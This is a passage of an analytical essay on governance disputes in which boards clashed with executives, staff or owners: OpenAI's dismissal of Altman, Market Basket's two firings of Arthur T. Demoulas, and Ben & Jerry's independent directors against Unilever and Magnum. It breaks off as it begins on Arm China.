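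These accounts can be reconciled. A part-time board learns about safety mostly from the chief executive, so directors need to be able to believe him in order to oversee it. They could have dismissed him over his candour while caring about candour mainly because of what the company was building. Staff had no way to work this out on Friday. The public statement was consistent with almost any theory, and many spread online.

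The accounts of the process conflict more directly. The board said it had followed "a deliberative review process". Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm nevertheless concluded that the board had acted within its discretion in dismissing him, and that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately.

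### Why the staff sided with Altman

When the board acted, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion. Thrive was also leading the investors' efforts to bring Altman back, so employees who wanted to sell had a strong financial reason to want him back too. Altman, however, took the employees' willingness to resign as proof of commitment. He said at Davos that mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many was most of their wealth.

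Neither argument is complete, because the value of the shares depended on what the other employees did. If the rest of the staff left, an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose most of that value whether or not she stayed. Her shares were a reason to stay only if she expected most of the others to stay. She also risked much less by signing than by quitting, particularly if she expected the board to give in.

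OpenAI's executives preferred to explain the staff's letter as loyalty. Anna Makanju, a vice president, said at Davos that employees thought Altman's return was the "right thing". Many surely did, but a public letter is a poor measure of how many. Once two-thirds of the staff had signed and Altman looked likely to return, an employee who privately agreed with the board had little reason to hold out and was possibly risking their career by doing so, much like the lone resisters in Cason and Mui's experiment. A secret ballot on Monday might have shown either 60% or 95% support for Altman.

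The board's weak public case angered people who might otherwise have waited. The letter is mostly about how the directors behaved and contains little about what Altman had or hadn't done. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation either.

Microsoft's offer changed the payoffs as well as what people expected of each other. It probably explains how a protest became a credible threat by almost the entire staff, but it cannot explain the resignations on Friday or the directors' call on Saturday, which came before it.

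The best evidence that expectations changed people's behaviour comes from Sutskever and Murati. Both had complained at length about Altman's conduct, and neither seems to have learned anything over the weekend that cleared him, yet both signed a letter demanding his return. Sutskever testified that he signed because he expected the company to collapse otherwise. There is no comparable record of what the other 745 signatories believed before and after. The episode is not a clean test of the theory because, although the board's legal rights stayed the same from Friday to Monday, the job offers available to employees changed.

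### Was the board bound to fail?

Many people concluded afterwards that the board had never really had the power to dismiss Altman. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that board members seemed to have lost their seats for doing the board's central job, and that this suggested the nonprofit was the "subordinate partner" of the business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, concluded more broadly that the bodies overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they appear.

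Others think the board could have won under slightly different circumstances. They point out that prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50% during those five days. They also object to calling the board "powerless", because an American president still has veto power after Congress overrides one of her vetoes.

One reply to the market evidence is that the odds reflected what traders knew. Traders could have been unsure about Altman's return even if Microsoft's position and the staff's other options had already settled the matter, just as a person who hasn't seen how a coin landed will still give even odds. As for the veto, a president has little power to block legislation if opponents reliably control two-thirds of both houses.

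There is good evidence that Microsoft's position was strong well before November. In 2022, Nadella complained in an email that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny", and he later secured rights to OpenAI's know-how. By 2023 Microsoft ran the computers and had an exclusive licence to commercialise the technology, though OpenAI could commercialise it too. Nadella testified that if OpenAI collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear." Microsoft could hire the staff and carry on, so it could back Altman whatever the board did.

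In the illustrative model, a board that has lost its computing partner and its investors needs about 86% of the staff to comply in order to prevail. If every employee also has a good job guaranteed elsewhere, even full compliance is not enough. On those invented numbers, what staff expected of one another mattered only until Microsoft made its offer, after which the board could not have prevailed.

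So the question is mostly whether Microsoft would have made the offer anyway. Its lawyers started at once, which suggests that it would have been ready. But Nadella said he feared a mass departure, set off by Brockman's decision to leave with Altman. If Brockman had stayed, if Murati had told her colleagues on Friday that she supported the decision, and if no director had phoned Altman on Saturday, Nadella would have had less reason to fear one. He might then have chosen to work with the new chief executive of a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. Altman offered more than once to leave. He texted Murati in the middle of the night that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

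That seems enough to reject the claim that the board was bound to fail, but it does not show that the board was likely to win. For the board to win, several people would have had to act differently, and some of them had good reasons for what they did.

### What a fuller explanation could have changed

The staff asked for written evidence, and the board had 52 pages of it. Publishing some examples on Friday would have given people something to discuss besides rumours. It would also have made those examples common knowledge, so an employee troubled by the one about the safety review could have expected some colleagues to be troubled too.

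But publication might have discredited the memo. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that much of it was second-hand. He had relied on Murati's account of what Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, had supposedly said about the safety review, and of a story she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He had not checked with either man, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Both men signed the staff's letter, and either could have disputed the memo within hours.

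To build a stronger case, the directors would have had to interview those executives, and every interview would have raised the risk that Altman found out. They believed he would then stop them, perhaps by changing the board. After Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, he had already discussed her possible departure with Sutskever. The directors may have had to choose between acting quickly with a case they could not defend in public and preparing a better one they might never get to use.

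The directors could have reduced the problem by relying less on their public statement and more on Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and whom the staff had to accept as their new chief. A few sentences from her on Friday evening, confirming that she had raised serious concerns herself, would probably have helped the board more than a long document signed by directors whom few employees knew. The board announced her appointment without first making sure that she would confirm this.

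## Market Basket, 2014 and 2025: the same executive dismissed twice

The board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014 and again in 2025. Staff and customers abandoned the stores in 2014 until he came back, but in 2025 nearly everyone kept working and shopping, and he did not return. The two dismissals are close to a rerun of the same crisis with a better-prepared board, which is impossible for OpenAI.

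### Two branches of one family

The founders' sons, George and Telemachus Demoulas, took over the chain. In 1990, after George had died, his branch of the family sued Telemachus's branch for fraudulently transferring shares to itself, and won. The branches still ran the company together, each choosing two of the seven directors and agreeing on the other three. Arthur T. is Telemachus's son, and his cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas, led George's branch.

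Arthur T. became chief executive in 2008. In *Post-Trial Opinion*, Laster (2026), the Delaware judge who heard the second dispute, calls him an excellent operator but an imperious leader who saw little need for a board. Arthur T. told the directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company."

Arthur T.'s position depended on one small group of relatives. When they changed sides, Arthur S.'s faction took control of the board, according to the Massachusetts court decision in *Arthur T. Demoulas, et al. v. Arthur S. Demoulas, et al*. Laster dates the switch to June 2014, but WBUR's *Market Basket Employees Protest Labor Changes* (2014) dates it to July 2013. The earlier date fits the Massachusetts case better, because Arthur T. was still president when his side went to court over the new board's decisions.

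### The summer of 2014

On 23 June 2014, the board fired Arthur T., citing his failure to give directors information or to meet them when they asked. It hired Felicia Thornton and James Gooch as joint chief executives. Seven top executives left in response, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Non-union Market Basket workers bring a complicated victory for labor* (2014). Employees worried that the new leaders would sell the chain or cut their pay. Staff in Burlington, Massachusetts, protested on 12 July, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder The Market Basket Strike*.

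Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, as Boston 25 News recalled in *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling* (2026). Store employees vowed not to stock the shelves, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. Even shoppers with no opinion about the Demoulas family had to buy vegetables elsewhere. Others boycotted the stores, and some taped receipts from rival supermarkets to Market Basket's windows, according to the Concord Monitor (2025).

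The workers had no union. PBS's *With jobs on the line, why are Market Basket employees so loyal* describes managers striking alongside the people they supervised, and Kochan (2014), in *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers*, describes executives, clerks and warehouse staff protesting together for a month. Because their managers were often protesting too, clerks had less reason than in most strikes to fear retaliation from them, and more reason to expect that others would join. Joining still carried some risk, because the company fired several organisers and laid off part-time staff as sales collapsed.

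Fortune (2014) reported that more than 10,000 workers attended a rally on 25 July in Tewksbury, where the company has its headquarters. Waging Nonviolence counted 25,000 workers from 61 of the 71 stores as effectively on strike by the end of the month. That was roughly the chain's whole workforce, so the figure is probably too high. Michigan Public (2025) reports only that "many" of the staff walked out.

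The company lost an estimated $10 million a day. Its annual revenue of $4.6 billion averages about $12.6 million a day, so if the estimate refers to sales, the company lost about four-fifths of them. Laster found that the dispute cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly bankrupted the company.

Arthur T. offered to buy out his cousins on 23 July. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire tried to broker a deal, and the two sides reached one on 27 August, 65 days after the dismissal. Arthur T. and his three sisters paid $1.6 billion for the other side's 50.5% stake. At the $3.5 billion valuation that Fortune quoted from a trade journal, the stake would have been worth almost $1.8 billion, so the cousins may have given up some money to end the dispute. Staff went back to work almost immediately, and the stores felt normal within two weeks, according to InsideLowell.

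Arthur T. says he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. A senior lieutenant testified that Arthur T. had asked him more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired Arthur T. The lieutenant would have understood from that question alone what his boss hoped for, and it gave him time to find out which managers would go along.

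The walkout left the board's formal authority intact but made the majority stake so costly to hold that its owners sold it. The new owners then chose a board that wanted Arthur T. back.

### A board that expected a fight

The buyout left Arthur T. with 28.4% of the shares and each sister with 20.4%. A trust for the siblings' 14 children held the rest. The sisters could outvote their brother whenever they agreed, and they increasingly felt that he was shutting them out. Between 2019 and 2023, they elected three outside directors, Steven Collins, Jay Hachigian and Michael Keyes, who became a majority of the five-member board.

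In August 2024, the board gave Arthur T. five requests. Four concerned budgets, approval of large projects, access to other managers, and a successor who was not one of his children. The fifth was that the company not celebrate the tenth anniversary of the 2014 walkout, but it did so five days later. CBS News' *Market Basket marks 10 years since unprecedented summer of employee protests* (2024) quotes a company video about a movement that "grew so big that it encompassed an entire region". Hachigian accepted that the publicity was good for the brand, but testified that he thought it "dangerous to be reminding the public of a boycott" when the board might soon be in a fight with Arthur T.

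At a heated meeting in January 2025, Arthur T. asked each director whether they would fire him. Hachigian and Collins said they would, depending on the circumstances. Hachigian then sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and he and Collins asked a recently retired executive whether a walkout or boycott would follow "if anything happened to Arthur". The retired executive doubted it. There is no sign that OpenAI's directors asked anyone a similar question.

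In April, Hachigian and Collins heard that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Hachigian admitted that he never checked these reports. The directors then learned that, without asking the board, Arthur T. had paid staff $15 million in bonuses, about $500 each, to thank them for their support in 2014. The three directors hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and three public relations firms, and formed an executive committee that excluded Arthur T.'s one remaining ally on the board.

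On 28 May 2025, they suspended Arthur T. with pay. They also suspended his two top lieutenants, Joe Schmidt and Tom Gordon, along with two of his children and his brother-in-law. They told the press that there were "credible allegations" of a planned walkout. Collins told Wallack (2025), a reporter for WBUR, "It's really one individual," and said this was an ordinary dispute between a board and a chief executive that did not involve customers or most workers.

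A board spokesperson added that Arthur T. had not shown the board a budget for five years, CNHI reported. This seems exaggerated, since Laster found that the board received annual budgets through 2021, while the company's lenders still required them. Even so, Market Basket's staff had specific accusations to consider, which OpenAI's employees never got from their board.

The directors did not bring in a new chief executive either, whereas in 2014 employees had two newcomers to direct their anger at. *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) quotes Hachigian as saying that much the same senior managers were running the company, that no store's reporting lines had changed and that staff had received their June bonuses on time.

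### Fifteen weeks without a walkout

Arthur T.'s supporters tried to rally people behind him. His spokesperson's firm set up a campaign called The Market Basket Way. Its website published contact details for the directors and the sisters, some of whom then received death threats. On 1 August, David D'Alessandro, a former insurance executive, called for a boycott in the Boston Globe, and the campaign repeated his call.

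Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to press employees for support, and waved at the security cameras. The board fired Schmidt and other loyalists in July, according to GBH's *Without Artie T., Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025). The company later won a court order against the visits.

Many employees were upset but afraid. Two headquarters workers who supported Arthur T. spoke to Chesto only anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Haley Patnode, a stocker in Concord, New Hampshire, told the Concord Monitor that staff "obviously love" him, but that she didn't want to risk her job. Her colleague Justin Prince had lost part-time work there during the 2014 dispute. People were already struggling to pay for the basics, he said, "so how are they going to go on strike?"

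Customers found this dispute harder to follow. One shopper told the Monitor that he had understood the 2014 dispute as "good Arthur" against "bad Arthur". The sisters had sided with the "good Arthur" then, and now he wondered, "Are they good people or bad people?" GBH's *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025) describes similar uncertainty in July.

On 2 September, Quinn Emanuel reported that Arthur T. had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout if the board fired him. The firm had interviewed 24 current and former employees, but it was also the directors' counsel, so its report was hardly independent. Mediation failed, and on 9 September, 104 days after suspending him, the board fired Arthur T. It sued to confirm the dismissal, filing Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025).

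More than 2,500 people answered a Boston.com poll, *‘I would join a boycott’* (2025), and most said they would stop shopping at Market Basket. Respondents were self-selected, and their answers did not commit them to a boycott. When The Salem News (2025) visited one of the chain's largest stores just before Christmas, 22 checkout lines were busy. A customer whose son had worked for the chain during the 2014 strike noted that employees had kept working this time, and said he would "probably not" shop elsewhere.

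Hard sales figures are scarce. Hachigian said that store sales were higher in one week of June than a year earlier, and Laster wrote only that the company had performed well since the dismissal. Some customers certainly left, but nobody could have hidden a collapse like the one in 2014. Shoppers still rated the chain highly in a survey that The Maine Wire (2026) reported in January.

### The court's answer

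By the three-day trial in December 2025, nobody disputed that the dismissal was legally valid. Arthur T. argued instead that the directors had acted in bad faith, to help his sisters win a family feud. Laster ruled against him on 20 April 2026, finding that the directors had rationally believed his resistance to oversight threatened the company. Delaware judges do not second-guess rational decisions that independent directors make in good faith. Laster did not have to decide whether a walkout would have happened.

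Arthur T. did not appeal. His spokesperson said that the courts "overwhelmingly favor" boards and that Arthur T. would keep trying to put things right by other means. Days after the ruling, the company named Chuck Casassa, a 50-year employee, as president but did not name a new chief executive, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Market Basket names Chuck Casassa president*.

The chain has kept expanding. *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (Dionne, 2026) gives the opening date as 6 November. One of the board's grievances had been that a lieutenant told the directors about Arthur T.'s purchase of a site in Scarborough only minutes before the public announcement.

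### Why the second dismissal held

The two disputes come close to a natural experiment because the executive, the company and the board's right to dismiss him were essentially the same in both. But much else had changed by 2025, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of beliefs.

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares on Arthur T.'s side** | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| **Majority owners** | Cousins, who sold | Sisters, who kept their shares |
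| **New management** | Two newly hired chief executives | Existing managers, then the finance chief |
| **Likely organisers** | Resigned in protest, or lost their jobs after protests began | Suspended on the first day |
| **Staff response** | Six-week walkout | No walkout |

Expectations alone do not easily explain why there was no second walkout in 2025. Employees knew that a walkout had once brought Arthur T. back, and the company had celebrated it across the region nine months before his suspension. If people coordinate on what worked last time, a second walkout, which Hachigian feared, should have been easier to start than the first.

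The board's tactics may explain why. In 2014, store workers saw executives resign and their own managers join the protests. In 2025, the board removed the people most likely to walk out first, before they could set an example. The executive's long suspension also left no obvious day to strike. A walkout in June would have protested an investigation that might still clear him. By September, employees had seen one another come to work for 15 weeks, which was much better evidence of what their colleagues would do than any campaign website.

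But coordination was probably less of an obstacle than a workforce of 30,000 suggests. In 2014, the shelves ran out of fresh food after only several hundred drivers and warehouse workers stopped work. Workers in a group that size can talk to one another, and in 2025 they had two well-known executives urging them on. If they still stayed at work, many of them probably didn't want a strike enough to risk their jobs.

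They also had less chance of winning one. Scott Latham, a business professor quoted by The Salem News, said from the start that Arthur T. lacked leverage as a minority shareholder. That can't fully explain the difference, because his side was also in the minority in 2014, and executives walked out a month before he offered to buy anyone's shares. The bigger change was that the majority was less willing to give way. In 2014, the cousins had an obvious buyer in the other half of the family. In 2025, the sisters' combined stake was worth about $2.9 billion at the $4.8 billion valuation Collins had used a year earlier, and two of them said they had no intention of selling the company. Even if one sister had changed sides, she and Arthur T. would have held only 48.8% and needed the trust's votes too.

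Even without knowing these percentages, staff could see that the owners were less likely to back down. In the illustrative model, this lowers the tipping point, so an employee will comply with the board's decision even if she expects fewer of her colleagues to comply. Employees also had less to gain from a strike. In 2014 they might have been striking to protect their pay, but in 2025 the board had promised that nothing would change for them and had so far kept its promise.

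Newer staff may have felt less attached to Arthur T. The chain had grown from 71 stores to 90 and added at least 5,000 jobs, and turnover must have replaced many of the 2014 strikers. InsideLowell's *Market Basket’s Next Walkout Might Start in The Merrimack Valley* argued that today's workers "won't walk out because someone tells them to". The few employees reporters interviewed don't fit this explanation well. Patnode plainly adored Arthur T. but was 14 during the first walkout. Prince remembered 2014 well and still thought a strike unrealistic, and one of the anonymous headquarters workers had been there for decades.

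Nobody surveyed the staff about what they expected of one another, so the best direct evidence is Prince's question about how people could afford to strike. He was guessing about his colleagues, as the belief account requires, but he based the guess on their finances. The retired executive also had doubts in January, before the board had said anything in public. In 2025, talk about who was strong or weak probably mattered less than the sisters' votes, the organisers' absence and the fact that staff were still paid on time.

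## Ben and Jerry's: an independent board against its parent company

Market Basket's directors could dismiss Arthur T. because the owners of most of the shares backed them, but the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker in Vermont, had to act against its only shareholder. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it gave the board some powers and promised not to override them. In 2021 the board used these powers to make a decision that Unilever opposed, and within a year Unilever had defeated it.

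### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign for progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms of Unilever's winning bid.

The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it.

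| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| **Social mission** | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| **Brand** | The board can block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and trademark licences |
| **Finance, operations and anything not listed** | Unilever |
| **Choice of chief executive** | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| **Staff** | The chief executive |

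Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the arrangement was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quote appears in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief the charity filed jointly with the company's independent directors.

The division was less clear than it looks in the table. The agreement lists trademark licensing among the things the board can block, although a licence is a contract that brings in revenue and so looks like an operational matter. The board could block a licence only if a majority "reasonably" found that it would damage the brand's essential integrity, and the two sides could easily disagree about what was reasonable. The social mission could "evolve", but only in ways consistent with the company's "historical" mission, which its articles call both "progressive"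 and "nonpartisan".

The board could also forbid things much more easily than it could get them done. Everyone who worked at Ben & Jerry's, including the people who ran its website, ultimately reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

### Two decades of private compromise

For about 20 years, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements privately. By the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. Closing a factory is clearly an operational decision, so the board's real authority seems to have extended beyond its formal authority. The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones.

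The relationship was not always friendly, and at times the directors considered suing. But both sides had reasons to compromise. Unilever had bought a brand whose appeal depended partly on its politics, and the directors needed Unilever's money and staff to do almost anything.

### The decision on Israel

Since the late 1980s, the businessman Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel. He also sold it in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. An amended licence dropped the territories that October, but Zinger kept selling in them. Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter conclude that Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel. If they are right,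 the board's decision about the brand's values also affected the company's whole Israeli market.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had inserted a sentence saying that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position, and accused Unilever and the chief executive of violating "the spirit and the letter" of the acquisition agreement. Unilever said on its website that it remained "fully committed" to Israel and welcomed the news that Ben & Jerry's would stay.

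According to the directors' brief, Unilever at first supported the board's decision to end the licence. It did not challenge the board's right to make that decision, but in effect it disputed the board's right to decide what happened next.

After the announcement, at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. The investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined the company's board. Zinger sued both Unilever and Ben and Jerry's. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. His existing licence, which the Ben and Jerry's board had refused to renew, had six months left.

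The board sued in July 2022, after the transfer had closed. The two sides settled that December and left Zinger's rights in place. In return, Unilever promised to "respect" the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by Mittal. Unilever had to consent to the choices but could not unreasonably refuse. It also agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective, and in 2023 it committed $2 million a year to these purchases for at least ten years.

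### From settlement to removal

The settlement held for less than two years. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. Unilever rejected her next choices too, and the board sued again that November.

The directors accuse Unilever of blocking four statements about Gaza and a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. They also say Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, Dave Stever, to fix his board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Stever left in 2025. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily and denies censoring anyone. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

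In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, with ter Kulve as chief executive. According to the directors' brief, Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within days it introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. This disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two others. The remaining independent directors left rather than sign a new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, and that the two who remained had links to the parent company.

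The merger agreement says that Unilever and its successors "shall not otherwise remove" a director without the written request of a majority of that director's class. The parties dispute whether making a director ineligible counts as removal. Magnum said in a statement printed in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with standard corporate governance. The directors' reading, that ineligibility is removal, seems more natural. If the owner may impose a nine-year limit and backdate it, nothing obvious stops it from imposing a one-year limit, which would leave directors with no protection from the ban on removal.

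### The courts in 2026

In spring 2026 the directors asked for an emergency order ahead of a board meeting. Judge Kevin Castel refused because they had waited nearly four months, according to The Rolling Cone, a newsletter sympathetic to them.

On 21 August, Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments, and the directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules. But he found that, under the merger agreement's "plain meaning", neither the independent directors nor the foundation had a right to sue on the company's behalf.

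That ruling matters more here than the number of claims. The directors had argued that their rights would be illusory if only a company under Unilever's control could enforce them. At the time of the merger, Food Online (2000) reported that two members of the board could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Castel evidently did not think these directors held that right. In the illustrative model's terms, the chance of outside enforcement (*q*) was much lower than the agreement's generous language suggested.

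Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes their experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. The company also planned to replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reported that Cohen objected that the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Under that agreement, the independent directors pick their own successors, but none of them were left by then.

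Magnum then accused Mittal herself of misconduct. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) describes counterclaims accusing her of abusive behaviour and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the accusations character assassination over her advocacy for Palestinians. She is separately suing Unilever for defamation.

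According to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026), the main suit was still pending on 1 December. The foundation said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called this account a "mischaracterization". Cohen was campaigning against Magnum, and Greenfield had resigned in protest in 2025. Customers do not seem to have joined their protest, since Magnum reported that the brand's sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter.

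### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of bodies like this board worry that they will do too little. A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but it cannot easily reward anyone for "benefiting humanity". Directors meant to protect such a mission therefore have little to gain by resisting investors, business partners, founders and staff who own shares. One article that Fried and Reiter cite predicts that these directors' influence will be "largely symbolic".

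Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that the opposite can too. They call such directors "guardians" and describe them as agents without principals, because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody. Nobody can dismiss guardians for being too timid or for being reckless. Guardians may hurt investors and also defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

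Fried and Reiter think the guardians' actions backfired at both companies whose investors had no power to remove them. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted its ice cream out of Israel, but Zinger, whose licence there was about to expire, ended up owning the business there permanently. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, partly over safety, Fried and Reiter think, but he came back, and researchers known for caring about safety later left to start rival companies. They doubt that directors who answered to people with money at stake would have caused either crisis.

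Fried and Reiter's remedy is an override, which they call a "kill switch". Anthropic's stockholders hold one, and Fried and Reiter expect it to deter the company's trustees from doing too much. If it doesn't, investors can remove the trustees. Fried and Reiter admit that the override also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They do not expect much from guardians at only one or two companies, because competitors will take the profitable opportunities those guardians turn down. They say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove.

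### How far two failures can take the argument

The argument rests on three companies, two of which had a crisis. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundations they consider well aligned with investors. They also leave out companies that have no outside investors, such as Patagonia. These exclusions make the cases more alike but leave almost nothing to compare them with.

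Anthropic's trust dates from 2023, and the absence of a crisis since then is very weak evidence that the override works. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI went between four and five, so there were two crises in about 26 years, or roughly one every 13. At that rate, a company with no override would have about a four-in-five chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis.

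The paper also discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its account of Ben & Jerry's leans towards Unilever on contested points. For example, it says the historical social mission was "exclusively" about things like sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, so taking a position on Israel fell outside it. This fits the priorities listed in the governing documents, but the directors' brief says the company had campaigned publicly on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before the merger.

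Fried and Reiter probably also overstate the harm to investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results within the same few days. The only divestment they quantify is by New York's pension fund, which held $111 million of shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but the Reuters headline they cite attributes this to a "GSK debacle", a failed takeover unrelated to Ben and Jerry's.

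The claim that the board defeated its own mission holds up better. The directors went to court over the transfer of the local business to Zinger, so they plainly did not see it as a success, although a defender could say that it achieved their aim of ending Ben & Jerry's part in the sales.

The same two cases also support critics who expect guardians to do too little. In both, the guardians tried something drastic and could not make it last. OpenAI's investors and staff got Altman back in five days without an override, and Unilever needed 11 months to undo the Ben and Jerry's board's decision. The guardians were legally secure but lacked the real authority to carry out their decisions. Neither case settles whether they tried to do too much or had the power to do too little.

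This does suggest a better argument for an override than deterrence. If guardians who face united opposition are going to lose anyway, a recognised procedure lets them lose without threats of mass resignation or years of lawsuits. With one, they also know beforehand how far they can go. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have "failed to understand the limits of their own power". With a clear override in the agreement, the directors might have bargained for a narrower policy on the settlements.

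The drawback of an override is that its use depends on how much a decision costs investors. Suppose delaying a product would cost them $5 billion and spare the public $50 billion in harm. Investors who care only about their returns would have as much reason to remove the guardians as if the delay spared the public nothing. An override is therefore most likely to stop the interventions that cost investors most. That may be worth accepting at an ice cream company, but Fried and Reiter themselves note that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity.

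### What the parent's words added

Unilever and Magnum disputed the board's authority in public, but the board lost almost entirely because they controlled people, contracts and money. The chief executive could add a sentence to the announcement because the website's staff worked for him. Zinger kept the business because Unilever could transfer the rights to him. The foundation says it is closing because its money stopped. The result would probably have been much the same if Unilever had publicly praised the board's independence from 2021 to 2025 while doing all these things.

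At OpenAI, hundreds of engineers had to decide whether to follow the board while guessing what the others would do. At Ben & Jerry's, one shareholder controlled the money and chose the person who ran the staff, so the decision did not depend on such guesses. In the illustrative model, the board's order then fails whatever people expect, unless a court steps in. Castel based his ruling on the text of the agreement, which press statements could not change.

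Public statements could have mattered more in filling the empty seats. Anyone invited to join the board in 2026 had to consider whether courts, staff and activists would treat it as the legitimate board while the former directors still claimed their seats. Magnum's insistence that it was following the merger agreement may have reassured the three people who accepted, though Castel's ruling a few days earlier probably reassured them more. There is no evidence about their reasons.

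Shared beliefs protected the board more than they weakened it. If the new term limit turns out to be lawful, the owner could perhaps have introduced something like it years earlier. Yet, as Fried and Reiter point out, everyone involved, including Unilever, acted for more than four years after the 2021 announcement as though nobody could remove these directors. Unilever argued with them, paid to settle with them and then separated itself from the whole business. The shared belief that the directors could not be removed may have kept them in office. That belief ended when Magnum changed the bylaws and no court stopped it.

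## Arm China and Nexperia: head-office orders that local managers refused

Unilever could rely on Ben & Jerry's staff to take orders from the chief executive it had chosen, but the head offices of two chip companies, Arm and Nexperia, could not rely on this in China. In both disputes, rival managers claimed to run the same Chinese business and gave its staff conflicting orders. The local managers kept control of Arm China for almost two years, and they have kept control of Nexperia's Chinese business for more than a year so far.

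### A dismissed chief executive who kept the seal

Arm designs the chip architecture used in most of the world's mobile devices. In 2018 its owner, the Japanese group SoftBank, sold 51% of Arm's Chinese business to investors led by Hopu, a Chinese fund, and Arm kept the other 49%. Allen Wu, who had run Arm's operations in China since 2009, became chairman and chief executive of the joint venture, Arm China.

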